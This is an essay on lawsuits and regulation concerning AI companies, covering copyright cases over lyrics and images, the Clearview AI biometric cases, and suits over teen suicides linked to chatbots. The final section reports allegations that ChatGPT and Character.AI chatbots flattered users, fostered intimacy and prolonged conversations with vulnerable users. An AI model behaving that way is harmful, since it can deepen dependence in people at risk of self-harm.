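### The German collecting society

Songwriters in Germany were better placed than independent musicians in America because a collecting society, GEMA, already had the authority to sue for them. GEMA acts for roughly 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers, who assign it their rights in advance, so it does not need a judge to certify a class. German copyright also exists without registration, so no one is excluded for failing to file a form.

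GEMA sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT repeated when users asked for them. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and held that storing them in a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, was itself copying. European law lets developers copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this exception did not cover memorised texts. It also held that OpenAI, rather than its users, was responsible for the lyrics ChatGPT produced. OpenAI disagreed with the decision, which was open to appeal.

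GEMA had also sued Suno for producing songs that closely resembled hits in its members' catalogue. GEMA won that case too, as *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reported on 1 August. Suno rejects the Munich ruling and is considering an appeal, according to *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). The Danish society Koda has also brought a claim against Suno.

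GEMA wants AI developers to take out licences. In 2024 it proposed that they pay 30% of their net income from generative AI, and two judgments in its favour make it easier to insist on some payment. A lyricist with one modest hit would receive a share without hiring a lawyer.

GEMA's victory fits both explanations of who wins. GEMA collects more than a billion euros a year and, in Galanter's terms, is a repeat player acting for one-shotters. But it also had a favourable legal rule, and rich American publishers have so far failed to win a comparable ruling in their own courts. ASCAP, a collecting society for American songwriters, could not have brought the same case because it licenses public performances and does not generally control copying. GEMA's victory also gives nothing to session guitarists, because GEMA represents songwriters and publishers, not performers.

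### A filter for song lyrics

The American counterpart to GEMA's case against OpenAI began in October 2023, when the publishing arms of Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic. They alleged that it had trained Claude on the lyrics of about 500 songs and that Claude would reproduce them.

The publishers asked for an order restraining Anthropic while the case continued. In January 2025, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement between the two parties about Claude's output. Anthropic had already built filters, which it calls guardrails, to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted lyrics. It agreed to keep them on its existing models, apply similar ones to new models, and investigate if the publishers reported that they were failing. The agreement did not cover training, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*.

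This sets a simple norm that a developer may keep training on lyrics while the judge considers the matter, but its chatbot must not recite them. It required little new work from Anthropic, which already had the filters, but it prevents the company from quietly removing them. How much it helps a songwriter outside the case depends on whether the filters block the lyrics of any recent song or only those on a list of titles that particular owners supplied.

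In March 2025, Lee refused to restrict training while the case was pending. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that she said the publishers wanted her to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had decided whether they were entitled to one.

The publishers also accuse Anthropic of contributing to infringement by Claude's users, which requires them to show that Anthropic knew what the users were doing. Lee had dismissed that claim for lack of facts showing this. The publishers then argued that a company would not build a filter against lyrics unless it knew that users were getting them, and in October 2025 she accepted this as plausible, according to Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers*. That gives developers a reason to hesitate before installing a filter that would protect small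 owners as well as large ones. The reason may be weaker since March 2026, when the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying, but litigants still disagree about how far that ruling reaches.

In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's answers, and that neither was fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Lee did not rule at a daylong hearing on 21 October. She seemed open to the view that "mash-up" lyrics written by Claude could be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the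 kinds of output in dispute.

Hong (2026), in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*, counts five music suits against Anthropic. The publishers that brought the first suit filed another in January 2026 over more than 20,000 works, seeking over $3 billion. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued in the late summer with the same law firm, Oppenheim and Zebrak. They argued that the $1.5 billion Anthropic had paid to book owners was too small to deter it. Anthropic accused the lawyers of recycling old allegations. BMG and Round Hill Music have sued separately.

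On 4 November, a federal judge in California dismissed the publishers' claims over the 20,000 songs, including those against Dario Amodei personally, though the publishers may amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

Individual songwriters have appeared mainly as supporters. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, a page that tracks the briefs, lists Songwriters of North America and the Artist Rights Alliance alongside the major trade associations on the publishers' side. The EFF, CCIA and a group of copyright professors wrote in support of Anthropic. Organisations of small creators were therefore able to present their views, but the publishers had chosen the claims.

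### Illustrators and film studios against Midjourney

In January 2023 three illustrators, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Midjourney, the art-sharing site DeviantArt and Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They proposed a class action for artists whose pictures the companies had used in training. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, 29 months later, and Warner Bros. that September. (The studios Universal and Warner Bros. are separate companies from the music groups with similar names.)

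The illustrators spent most of those 29 months getting past the first stage. Judge William Orrick in San Francisco dismissed most of their complaint in October 2023. McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their copyrights, so only Andersen, who draws the comic *Sarah's Scribbles*, could continue with an infringement claim. The artists then filed a longer complaint with more plaintiffs, and in August 2024 Orrick let the main infringement claims proceed, partly on the theory that the image model might itself contain copies of their work. He dismissed their claims under section 1202.

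Lawyers expected motions in 2026 that could decide the case, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026) shows that, as of February, the hearing on those motions was scheduled for 4 November, almost four years after the artists sued.

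The studios' money helped them present their complaint, but it was easier to write than the artists' mainly because of what the studios own. Copyright protects a distinctive character wherever it appears, so they could put Midjourney's pictures of Darth Vader and Bart Simpson beside the originals. Copyright does not protect an artist's style, which is what many illustrators fear losing. A painter may lose a commission to a generated picture that imitates their style without copying any identifiable painting. The artists therefore depend far more on the argument that training itself was unlawful.

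Midjourney answers both suits with fair use. Against the studios, it also seeks information about their own use of AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reported that in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some of this information but rejected Midjourney's broader requests. The order covered only AI used for pictures and video that consumers would see. Sizov's *Midjourney* (2026) explains that the company wants the rest, including information about any models the studios use internally to sketch storyboards. If the studios also train on other people's work, Midjourney can call the practice an industry custom. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, had called such requests a fishing expedition. An illustrator working alone has much less information of this kind to disclose.

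By the summer of 2026, neither case had forced a change in the images Midjourney lets users generate. The studios say Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity and could block their characters the same way. Warner Bros. alleged that Midjourney temporarily stopped users from animating some of those characters, then lifted the restriction. In August the studios were still opposing Midjourney's attempt to use the Supreme Court's ruling about internet providers to narrow their case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

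So Disney, despite its legal resources, is waiting alongside the illustrators. If the studios settle, the terms may not suit them both. Singer says the studios want Midjourney to stop copying their films and shows, not to close down. A filter that recognises characters such as Darth Vader, or a licence to use them, could meet much of that demand. Neither would benefit an illustrator whose drawings helped train the model to shade a face.

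### Getty's expensive defeat

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and advertisers, is the best evidence that money does not guarantee a win in these cases. It announced a suit against Stability AI in London in the same month that the illustrators sued in San Francisco, and made much the same complaint about millions of its pictures. Unlike the illustrators' case, Getty's went to trial, in June 2025.

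Shortly before the trial, Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, told CNBC that the company was spending "millions and millions of dollars" on a single case and could not afford to pursue every infringement it found. A freelance photographer, with far less money than Getty, can hardly expect to afford such a case.

Despite its spending, Getty did not get the ruling it wanted. Near the end of the trial it dropped its main claim, that training Stable Diffusion had infringed its copyrights, because British copyright law does not cover copying on servers abroad and Getty lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. Getty also dropped its claim over the pictures users generated, since Stability had by then blocked the prompts in question. That block, a kind of filter, was perhaps the most practical result Getty obtained.

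On 4 November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith rejected most of Getty's remaining claims. Getty had argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. She held that it was not, because the model did not store the photographs, but later gave Getty permission to appeal that point. Getty won only a narrow point about trade marks, because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced images bearing its watermark. One week after her ruling, the Munich court reached its different conclusion about OpenAI's models, on evidence that they could repeat whole lyrics.

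The photographers behind Getty's catalogue did worse. Getty tried to include a claim on behalf of tens of thousands of them who had licensed their work to it exclusively, but in January 2025 Smith refused to let it go forward as a group action. She refused because the proposed group consisted of people whose pictures Stability had infringed, and nobody could identify its members until the court had decided the case.

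Getty was also suing Stability in the United States, first in Delaware, where the two companies argued for more than two years over whether the court had jurisdiction. In August 2025 Getty dropped that case and refiled in federal court in San Francisco, where the illustrators' claim about training had already survived Stability's attempts to dismiss it.

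## Clearview AI: a civil liberties group, a class action and regulators against one company

People who appear in a photograph usually own no rights in it, unlike Getty and the illustrators, who owned rights in the pictures that developers copied. Few could show that they lost money because a company copied a photograph of them. Clearview AI, based in New York, copied billions of photographs of people from the web to build a facial recognition system. A civil liberties group sued it for an order restricting its business, class action lawyers sued it mainly for money, and privacy groups complained about it to regulators in Europe. Because they were all responding to the same conduct, their results are easier to compare than those of the copyright cases.

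### A search engine for faces

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. Its software automatically collects photographs from public websites, including social media, and turns the geometry of each face into a set of numbers. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person from the database, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages can reveal the stranger's name, relationships, politics and religion, as Hamilton (2026) explained for the federal appeals court in Chicago in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*.

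Clearview's early customers were mainly police forces and retailers, including Macy's. In January 2020 the New York Times published an exposé of the company, which by then held three billion images. The law firm Loevy & Loevy filed the first federal class action four days later.

### The Illinois biometric law

The strongest claims against Clearview relied on Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which governs how private companies handle fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand or eye. A company must get a person's written consent before collecting such data. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it, and may disclose it only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant. Clearview had scraped its photographs without asking for consent.

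The act also has a private right of action, which lets people sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, or their actual losses if those are higher. A winner can also recover lawyers' fees and ask for a court order to stop the conduct. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. These fixed sums work roughly like statutory damages for a registered book, but people don't have to register their faces to claim them.

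These sums can multiply quickly. In 2023, in a case about employees of the hamburger chain White Castle who scanned their fingers at work, the same court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. The judges invited the legislature to clarify what it had intended, and in 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery, however many scans the company had made. On 1 April 2026 the appeals court in Chicago applied that limit to cases already pending in 2024, according to the law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes the companies in those cases as facing "astronomical exposure".

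The amendment made less difference to Clearview than to an employer like White Castle. If Clearview's database included five million Illinois residents, paying each of them $1,000 just once would cost $5 billion, more than 20 times the company's estimated value.

### What the civil liberties group won

On 28 May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the Illinois act in a state court in Chicago. The ACLU's website lists the Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation, the Sex Workers Outreach Project Chicago and Mujeres Latinas en Acción among its fellow plaintiffs, which sued on behalf of their members and clients. A woman hiding from a violent former partner can change her address and phone number but not her face, so anyone with one photograph of her and access to Clearview might find her new contact details.

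The groups wanted a court order rather than damages. That suited people who needed to stay hidden, since $1,000 would not make up for being found. It also meant that Clearview's shortage of money, which later shaped the class action, did not weaken the groups' position.

The two sides settled, and the court entered a consent order on 11 May 2022. The ACLU's *Signed Settlement Agreement* permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies and individuals access to its database, paid or free, anywhere in the United States, unless the access complies with the Illinois act. Clearview also may not serve state or local agencies in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Illinois residents can ask Clearview to keep their pictures out of search results, but must upload a photograph of themselves to do so.

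The nationwide ban protects people in states that have nothing like the Illinois act. A landlord in Georgia, for example, cannot buy a search to look into a tenant's private life. No other proceeding against Clearview has protected so many people.

The ACLU presented the settlement as a big win and Clearview called it "a huge win", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*. Both claims had some merit. In May 2020, in one of the first suits under the same act, Clearview had told a court that it was ending its contracts with private companies. The order made that promise permanent and enforceable, much as the agreement over song lyrics did with Anthropic's filters. But Clearview's main business was selling to the police, which the settlement did not restrict outside Illinois.

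The ACLU would have struggled to get more under the Illinois act, which governs private companies and exempts contractors working for Illinois agencies. Adam Schwartz, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, praised the act as a model but told *Security Management* that such laws must also ban government use of facial recognition (*Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business*).

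The settlement therefore left out anyone with reason to fear a government search. Cushing and Masnick note on the technology blog Techdirt that US immigration authorities pay for Clearview. Pipitone reports in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that Nashville's airport police have used it since May 2020, so their searches continued throughout the lawsuits. The searches may soon reveal more. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview was testing a tool that uses a person's face to look for their possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates.

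### A class action against a company that could not pay

The federal courts sent eleven class actions from four districts to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago. The plaintiffs' lawyers proposed a class of everyone in the United States whose face was in Clearview's database, with subclasses for Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, whose laws gave residents extra claims. The clearest change in Clearview's conduct that the class action has produced came in June 2021, when the company agreed to stop distributing the face data of Illinois residents after the plaintiffs asked for an injunction.

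Clearview's lack of money was its best protection against a large payment. Wayne Andersen, a retired judge who mediated the case, concluded that the company could not pay even tens of millions of dollars. If it went bankrupt, investors with a claim on its technology would be paid before the class. Anthropic had enough money to settle with the authors who sued it, whereas Clearview's victims had an enormous legal claim against a small company.

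The lawyers therefore settled for a share of the company's future value. Under the deal approved in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (N.D. Ill. 2025), the class would receive the value of a 23% stake. Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. Clearview would pay if it listed on the stock market, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the class's right to the money or, until 30 September 2027, demand cash equal to 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement took effect.

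Richer companies had given up a much smaller share of their value. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims under the same Illinois act, less than 1% of its market value.

The lawyers were to receive 39.1% of whatever the class got, or about $20 million at the estimated value, compared with 6.8% in the Anthropic case. The percentages differ partly because Anthropic's fund was 29 times as large. The Clearview lawyers also risked getting nothing, because they would be paid only when the class was.

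Illinois residents would get ten shares each, people from the other three states five, and everyone else one. The value of a share depends on how many people claim and where they live. Suppose that 100,000 people claimed, 40,000 of them from Illinois, 30,000 from the other three states and 30,000 from elsewhere. The $31.5 million left after fees would then pay about $543 to each claimant from Illinois, $272 to each from the other three states and $54 to everyone else.

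The administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. Because the class included most of the country, fewer than one member in a thousand would have been paid. Clearview had no names or addresses for the faces in its database, so the administrator had to rely on online advertisements and press releases to reach class members. The Anthropic settlement had a list of titles to work from, and owners claimed most of the books.

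The settlement did not restrict what Clearview could do. An objector named Lee told the court that she did not care if Clearview went bankrupt, because she wanted "the bad behavior to be stopped". The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, led by Vermont, also opposed the deal. They argued that the class might never be paid, that the lawyers' share was too high, and that a 23% stake would not "redirect the company's moral compass". The deal arguably gave class members a financial interest in the conduct they had sued over, because they would be paid more if Clearview sold more searches of their faces.

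Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. She reasoned that only the Illinois act offered a strong basis for restricting Clearview, and that the ACLU had already obtained most of what the act could provide. Her reasoning is persuasive on the law, but it means the class would have given up its claims without gaining any new protection.

### Why the appeals court threw out the settlement

Two class members from outside the four favoured states, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed with help from the *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* team at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reported that by then 24 states and the District of Columbia supported the objectors.

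On 13 July 2026 the appeals court set the approval aside. Hamilton objected that every representative who approved the settlement belonged to one of the four favoured states, so nobody had bargained for the people who would get one share of the money. He thought one share might be fair, given how weak their claims were, but a court could not tell unless somebody with only those claims had taken part. He did not object to paying people with a stake in the company or to the lack of an order against it.

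All eight original representatives had refused the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. The lawyers said the eight had other strategies in mind, such as settling only for an order, suing until Clearview went bankrupt, or pursuing its customers. Hamilton called the replacement a potential "red flag" and told Coleman to consider it if the parties settle again.

He compared the case to a 2011 ruling that rejected a copyright settlement because nobody had separately represented the owners of the weakest claims. Alsup had avoided that conflict by leaving unregistered owners out of the Anthropic class, so they kept their right to sue. The Clearview class included people with weak claims, who would have given them up for a small and uncertain payment under the settlement.

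The ruling gives people outside the four states a better chance of a fair hearing but may not get them much more money. Hamilton accepted the general terms, so the lawyers could add a representative for everyone else and negotiate a similar deal. By early December 2026 they had not announced one, and class members had received nothing almost seven years after the first suit.

### European fines and British appeals

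The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, covers personal data of every kind, so Europeans did not need a special law on biometrics. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Public authorities enforce these laws, including against developers that train chatbots on Europeans' posts. Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021) reported that privacy groups complained about Clearview to several regulators in May 2021. A complaint costs the groups little, because the regulator investigates and pays for any legal fight.

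The regulators agreed with the groups, and five of them fined the company:

| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for failing to comply |

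All five also ordered Clearview to stop breaking the law, and most told it explicitly to delete their residents' data. Austria's authority found against it in 2023 but did not fine it.

The EU fines total €95.7 million, close to half of Clearview's value in early 2024, but Clearview is not known to have paid any of them. It responded to the Dutch fine by saying it had no office or customers in the EU, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' penalties. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* describes the case as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing privacy rights, and one that is going badly.

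Clearview fought the British fine in court, and the regulator cannot collect it while an appeal is pending. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled for the company because its customers were foreign governments engaged in law enforcement and national security, which the tribunal considered outside the GDPR. A higher tribunal reversed most of that decision in October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025). Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it from 19 to 21 October 2026.

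The dispute is about whether Clearview monitors people in Britain, because the British law applies to foreign companies that do. Clearview argues that it supplies a search tool and that any monitoring is done by its customers, whose work for foreign states is exempt. The campaign group Privacy International intervened on the regulator's side, arguing that a private company cannot claim an exemption that belongs to governments (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

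Clearview also told the judges that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A photograph on the web rarely shows where its subject lives, so a company that had to remove every British face might have to remove many others too. The court had not ruled by early December.

Each side had three barristers from the same London chambers (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). The regulator has kept up its case for more than four years, which the groups that first complained might not have been able to afford. The regulator's weakness was therefore the difficulty of reaching a company with no British business, rather than a lack of lawyers.

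Clearview has kept scraping images. It held about ten billion in October 2021 and now reportedly holds more than 60 billion, according to the law firm Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*. Regulators have had more effect on Clearview's customers, who are within their reach. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview. Europeans are therefore better protected from searches by their own police than from searches by American police.

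### Without the Illinois law

The ACLU's claims rested on the Illinois act, so without it there would have been no nationwide ban on private access. The press coverage might have driven away some retailers, but Clearview could have returned to them once the attention faded.

Apart from a request for a declaration that Clearview had broken the law, the nationwide class's only claim for Americans elsewhere was unjust enrichment, meaning that Clearview had profited unfairly at their expense. Hamilton called this speculative, and the objectors could not name one class action over biometric data in which such a claim had led to a court order. California, New York and Virginia had laws against using a person's picture without consent, but no court had applied them to facial recognition. Coleman described claims under these laws as "square-peg-round-hole".

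Clearview's later conduct also suggests that specific laws matter. When a new state privacy law required it, Clearview extended its opt-out beyond Illinois or stopped doing business in the state. California and Virginia residents gained an opt-out, but New Yorkers had not by July 2026, when their legislature was still considering a biometric bill. Virginia's law leaves enforcement to its attorney general, so a private right of action is not always necessary. Europe also had strong rules, but Clearview could ignore them because it had little to lose there.

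None of the people suing Clearview was rich, and the company could not afford to pay them, so the simple claim that money decides these cases does not fit. Organisation mattered more. The ACLU's Illinois branch had campaigned for the act in 2008, and twelve years later the ACLU had lawyers ready to use it, which is how Galanter's repeat players behave. Businesses also gained from the legislature, which cut the act's damages in 2024.

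The ban on Clearview serving Illinois police and other local agencies expires in May 2027. The act exempts contractors working for those agencies, so it may not stop Clearview from selling to them again.

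## Chatbots and self-harm: families, state attorneys general and product changes

Clearview's opponents could rely on an Illinois law written for the conduct they complained about, but parents who blamed a chatbot for a child's death had no such law when the first of them sued in October 2024. They were also one-shotters, since a bereaved family has one case and hopes never to return to court. Yet within about a year two developers had changed how their chatbots treat teenagers, and by October 2026 nine states had sued one of those developers.

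### A chatbot as a defective product

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, many from fiction. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of these characters and died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired both founders.

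Garcia (2024) included claims of negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, but its most important claim was strict product liability. Under this doctrine, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that the maker was careless. Judges developed the doctrine for physical goods such as cars and power tools. It also let Garcia's lawyers focus on the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than on the chatbot's words, which the company would say the First Amendment protects.

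The company argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, even when a minor had died, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. It added that users have a right to receive what the chatbots produce, and that the order Garcia wanted would change the chatbots for all of them.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report carried by the Free Speech Center, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output.

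In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman thought the ruling was badly wrong. In his view, words strung together are speech by definition, and nobody can describe a defect in a chatbot app without describing what the chatbot says. He also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court weakened that point a month later, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

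His objection to the line between design and content is harder to answer. A missing age check or reporting button is a defect regardless of what the characters say. But the families care most about what a chatbot says to a person in crisis.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because the model behind the app had allegedly originated at Google. Goldman warned that any company supplying a model for other people's apps might then be liable for what those apps did. Such companies might stop supplying outsiders, which would leave the market to a few large firms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation makes a similar argument about strict copyright rules.

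### A settlement with no public terms

A defendant in federal court cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as the free speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The companies therefore faced discovery and a possible trial before any appeals court would have to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. On 7 January 2026, Garcia and the defendants told the court they had agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

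The defendants settled four more families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at the same time. Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the terms were not available. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers said in a joint statement that the families would continue their advocacy and that the company would push others in the industry to adopt similar safety standards. The statement did not commit the company to any particular feature.

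A family may have good reasons to accept such terms. A trial would have made strangers argue over a dead child's private messages, perhaps for years. But other users cannot tell whether the companies promised to change anything, so nobody outside the agreement can complain if the companies break a promise. Another family's lawyer cannot use the settlement amount to judge a later offer. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could decide whether Conway was right about speech.

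The book authors' settlement with Anthropic was more open, because a judge had to approve it and class members could object. Individual plaintiffs usually need no such approval, so Garcia's case left only a trial judge's ruling and a lot of publicity. In its *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026), the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed "some small measure of justice" for the families but warned against treating the settlement as an ending.

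Garcia campaigned for changes beyond her own case, unlike Galanter's one-shotter, who cares only about the result of their own. Four months before she settled, she testified to a Senate committee, criticising chatbots whose memory builds up "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). She also supported a California bill on companion chatbots, which became law in October 2025.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

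On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) made seven claims. Four alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked proper warnings; both allegations were made under strict liability and again under negligence. The others were wrongful death, a claim on behalf of Adam's estate, and a breach of California's unfair competition law.

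The Raines also said that OpenAI could block users who asked for copyrighted material but had chosen not to use that technology in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they are right, OpenAI gave stronger protection to copyright holders, whose interests had already led to lawsuits, than to users at risk of self-harm.

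A filter for self-harm would need more judgment than one for song lyrics. Despair is much harder to recognise than a lyric, and a chatbot that abruptly ends a conversation may leave a person in danger more alone. These difficulties are a reason to design the filter carefully, and copyright owners had a two-year head start in making developers do such work.

On 6 November 2025 two organisations that had represented Garcia, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law), filed seven more suits against OpenAI. They then asked the California courts to put those suits and the Raines' before one judge. Their petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), describes eight ChatGPT users, five of whom had died, aged 16 to 48. All eight had used the GPT-4o model, and all the alleged harm dated from April 2025 or later. The lawyers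 blamed the model's flattery, humanlike manner, memory for intimate details and tendency to prolong conversations.

In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the shared evidence and legal arguments, but unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and can get its own verdict. OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, acting for the estate of a woman whose son had killed her. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases and paused them until a new judge took over. The pause included the Raines' case, which they had filed with a different law firm ten weeks before the next seven families sued.

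The group had grown to about two dozen suits by a hearing in July 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, in litigation that could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. None had gone to trial by then. A separate federal case is proceeding at the same time because Judge Richard Seeborg doubted that the state proceedings would settle it, according to *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* (Courthouse News).

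OpenAI argues in court filings that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, according to The San Francisco Focal. If the court agrees, the families lose their strict liability claims and must prove that OpenAI was careless. The families answer that choosing emotional intimacy over safety is a design decision like any other. Conway's ruling supports them, but it does not bind a California state court.

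### Who supplied the capacity

None of these families could have paid for the work needed to prepare the cases. According to the petition's estimate, preparing the first eight would require depositions of at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and searches through terabytes of records.

Unlike the illustrator's small claim, a wrongful death claim might win millions of dollars from a jury, so a law firm may take it for a share of the recovery. Coordinating many cases then makes each one cheaper. Suppose the shared work costs $6 million and the firms take 40% of what they win. A single case would have to yield $15 million on average to cover that cost. With 33 cases, the average needed falls to about $455,000 each, although every family's own evidence costs extra. Lawyers therefore also have a reason to keep adding clients.

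The Social Media Victims Law Center began in 2021 by suing social media companies over harm to young people. Tech Justice Law is a non-profit that describes its work as strategic litigation and advocacy, which means choosing cases partly for their effect on law and public opinion. Both groups had been investigating chatbots since July 2024, and by November 2025 they had six cases pending against Character.AI and seven against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law had also prepared the Raines' suit, largely from the findings about Character.AI, and filed it with the law firm Edelson before leaving the case. Like the book authors, the families hired lawyers who had a repeat player's experience.

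Large trial firms have joined them. The Lanier Law Firm represents one of the families, and Mark Lanier also represented K.G.M., the young woman whose social media addiction case was the first to reach trial. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) reported that TikTok and Snap settled with her before the jury was chosen, leaving Meta and YouTube as the remaining defendants. McKool Smith, another trial firm, joined two of the suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October.

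The lawyers' choice of clients has shaped the cases. The petition mentions dozens of other possible claimants whom the two groups were still investigating. The cases they filed first involved very serious injuries and the same product, model and period of a few months, which helps the lawyers argue that one design was defective. A person who became moderately dependent on ChatGPT, or who used several chatbots, would have been a weaker client.

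Lawyers with many clients can also have interests that differ from those of any one client. In the petition, the lawyers told the court that mass claims almost always settle after coordination, and that coordination would allow a "more global approach" to a deal. A family that wants a public verdict may not welcome this. The Raines' objections may reflect such a difference, though they also had an interest in speed because they had the oldest case and their own firm. In August Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the cases, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee. He warned the lawyers to avoid duplicated work and expense, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

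### The states follow the families

According to Rinkerman (2026), Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when it filed suit against the company and Altman in June 2026, and its attorney general also opened a criminal investigation. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that each of the eight sued in its own state court, but that they share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common.

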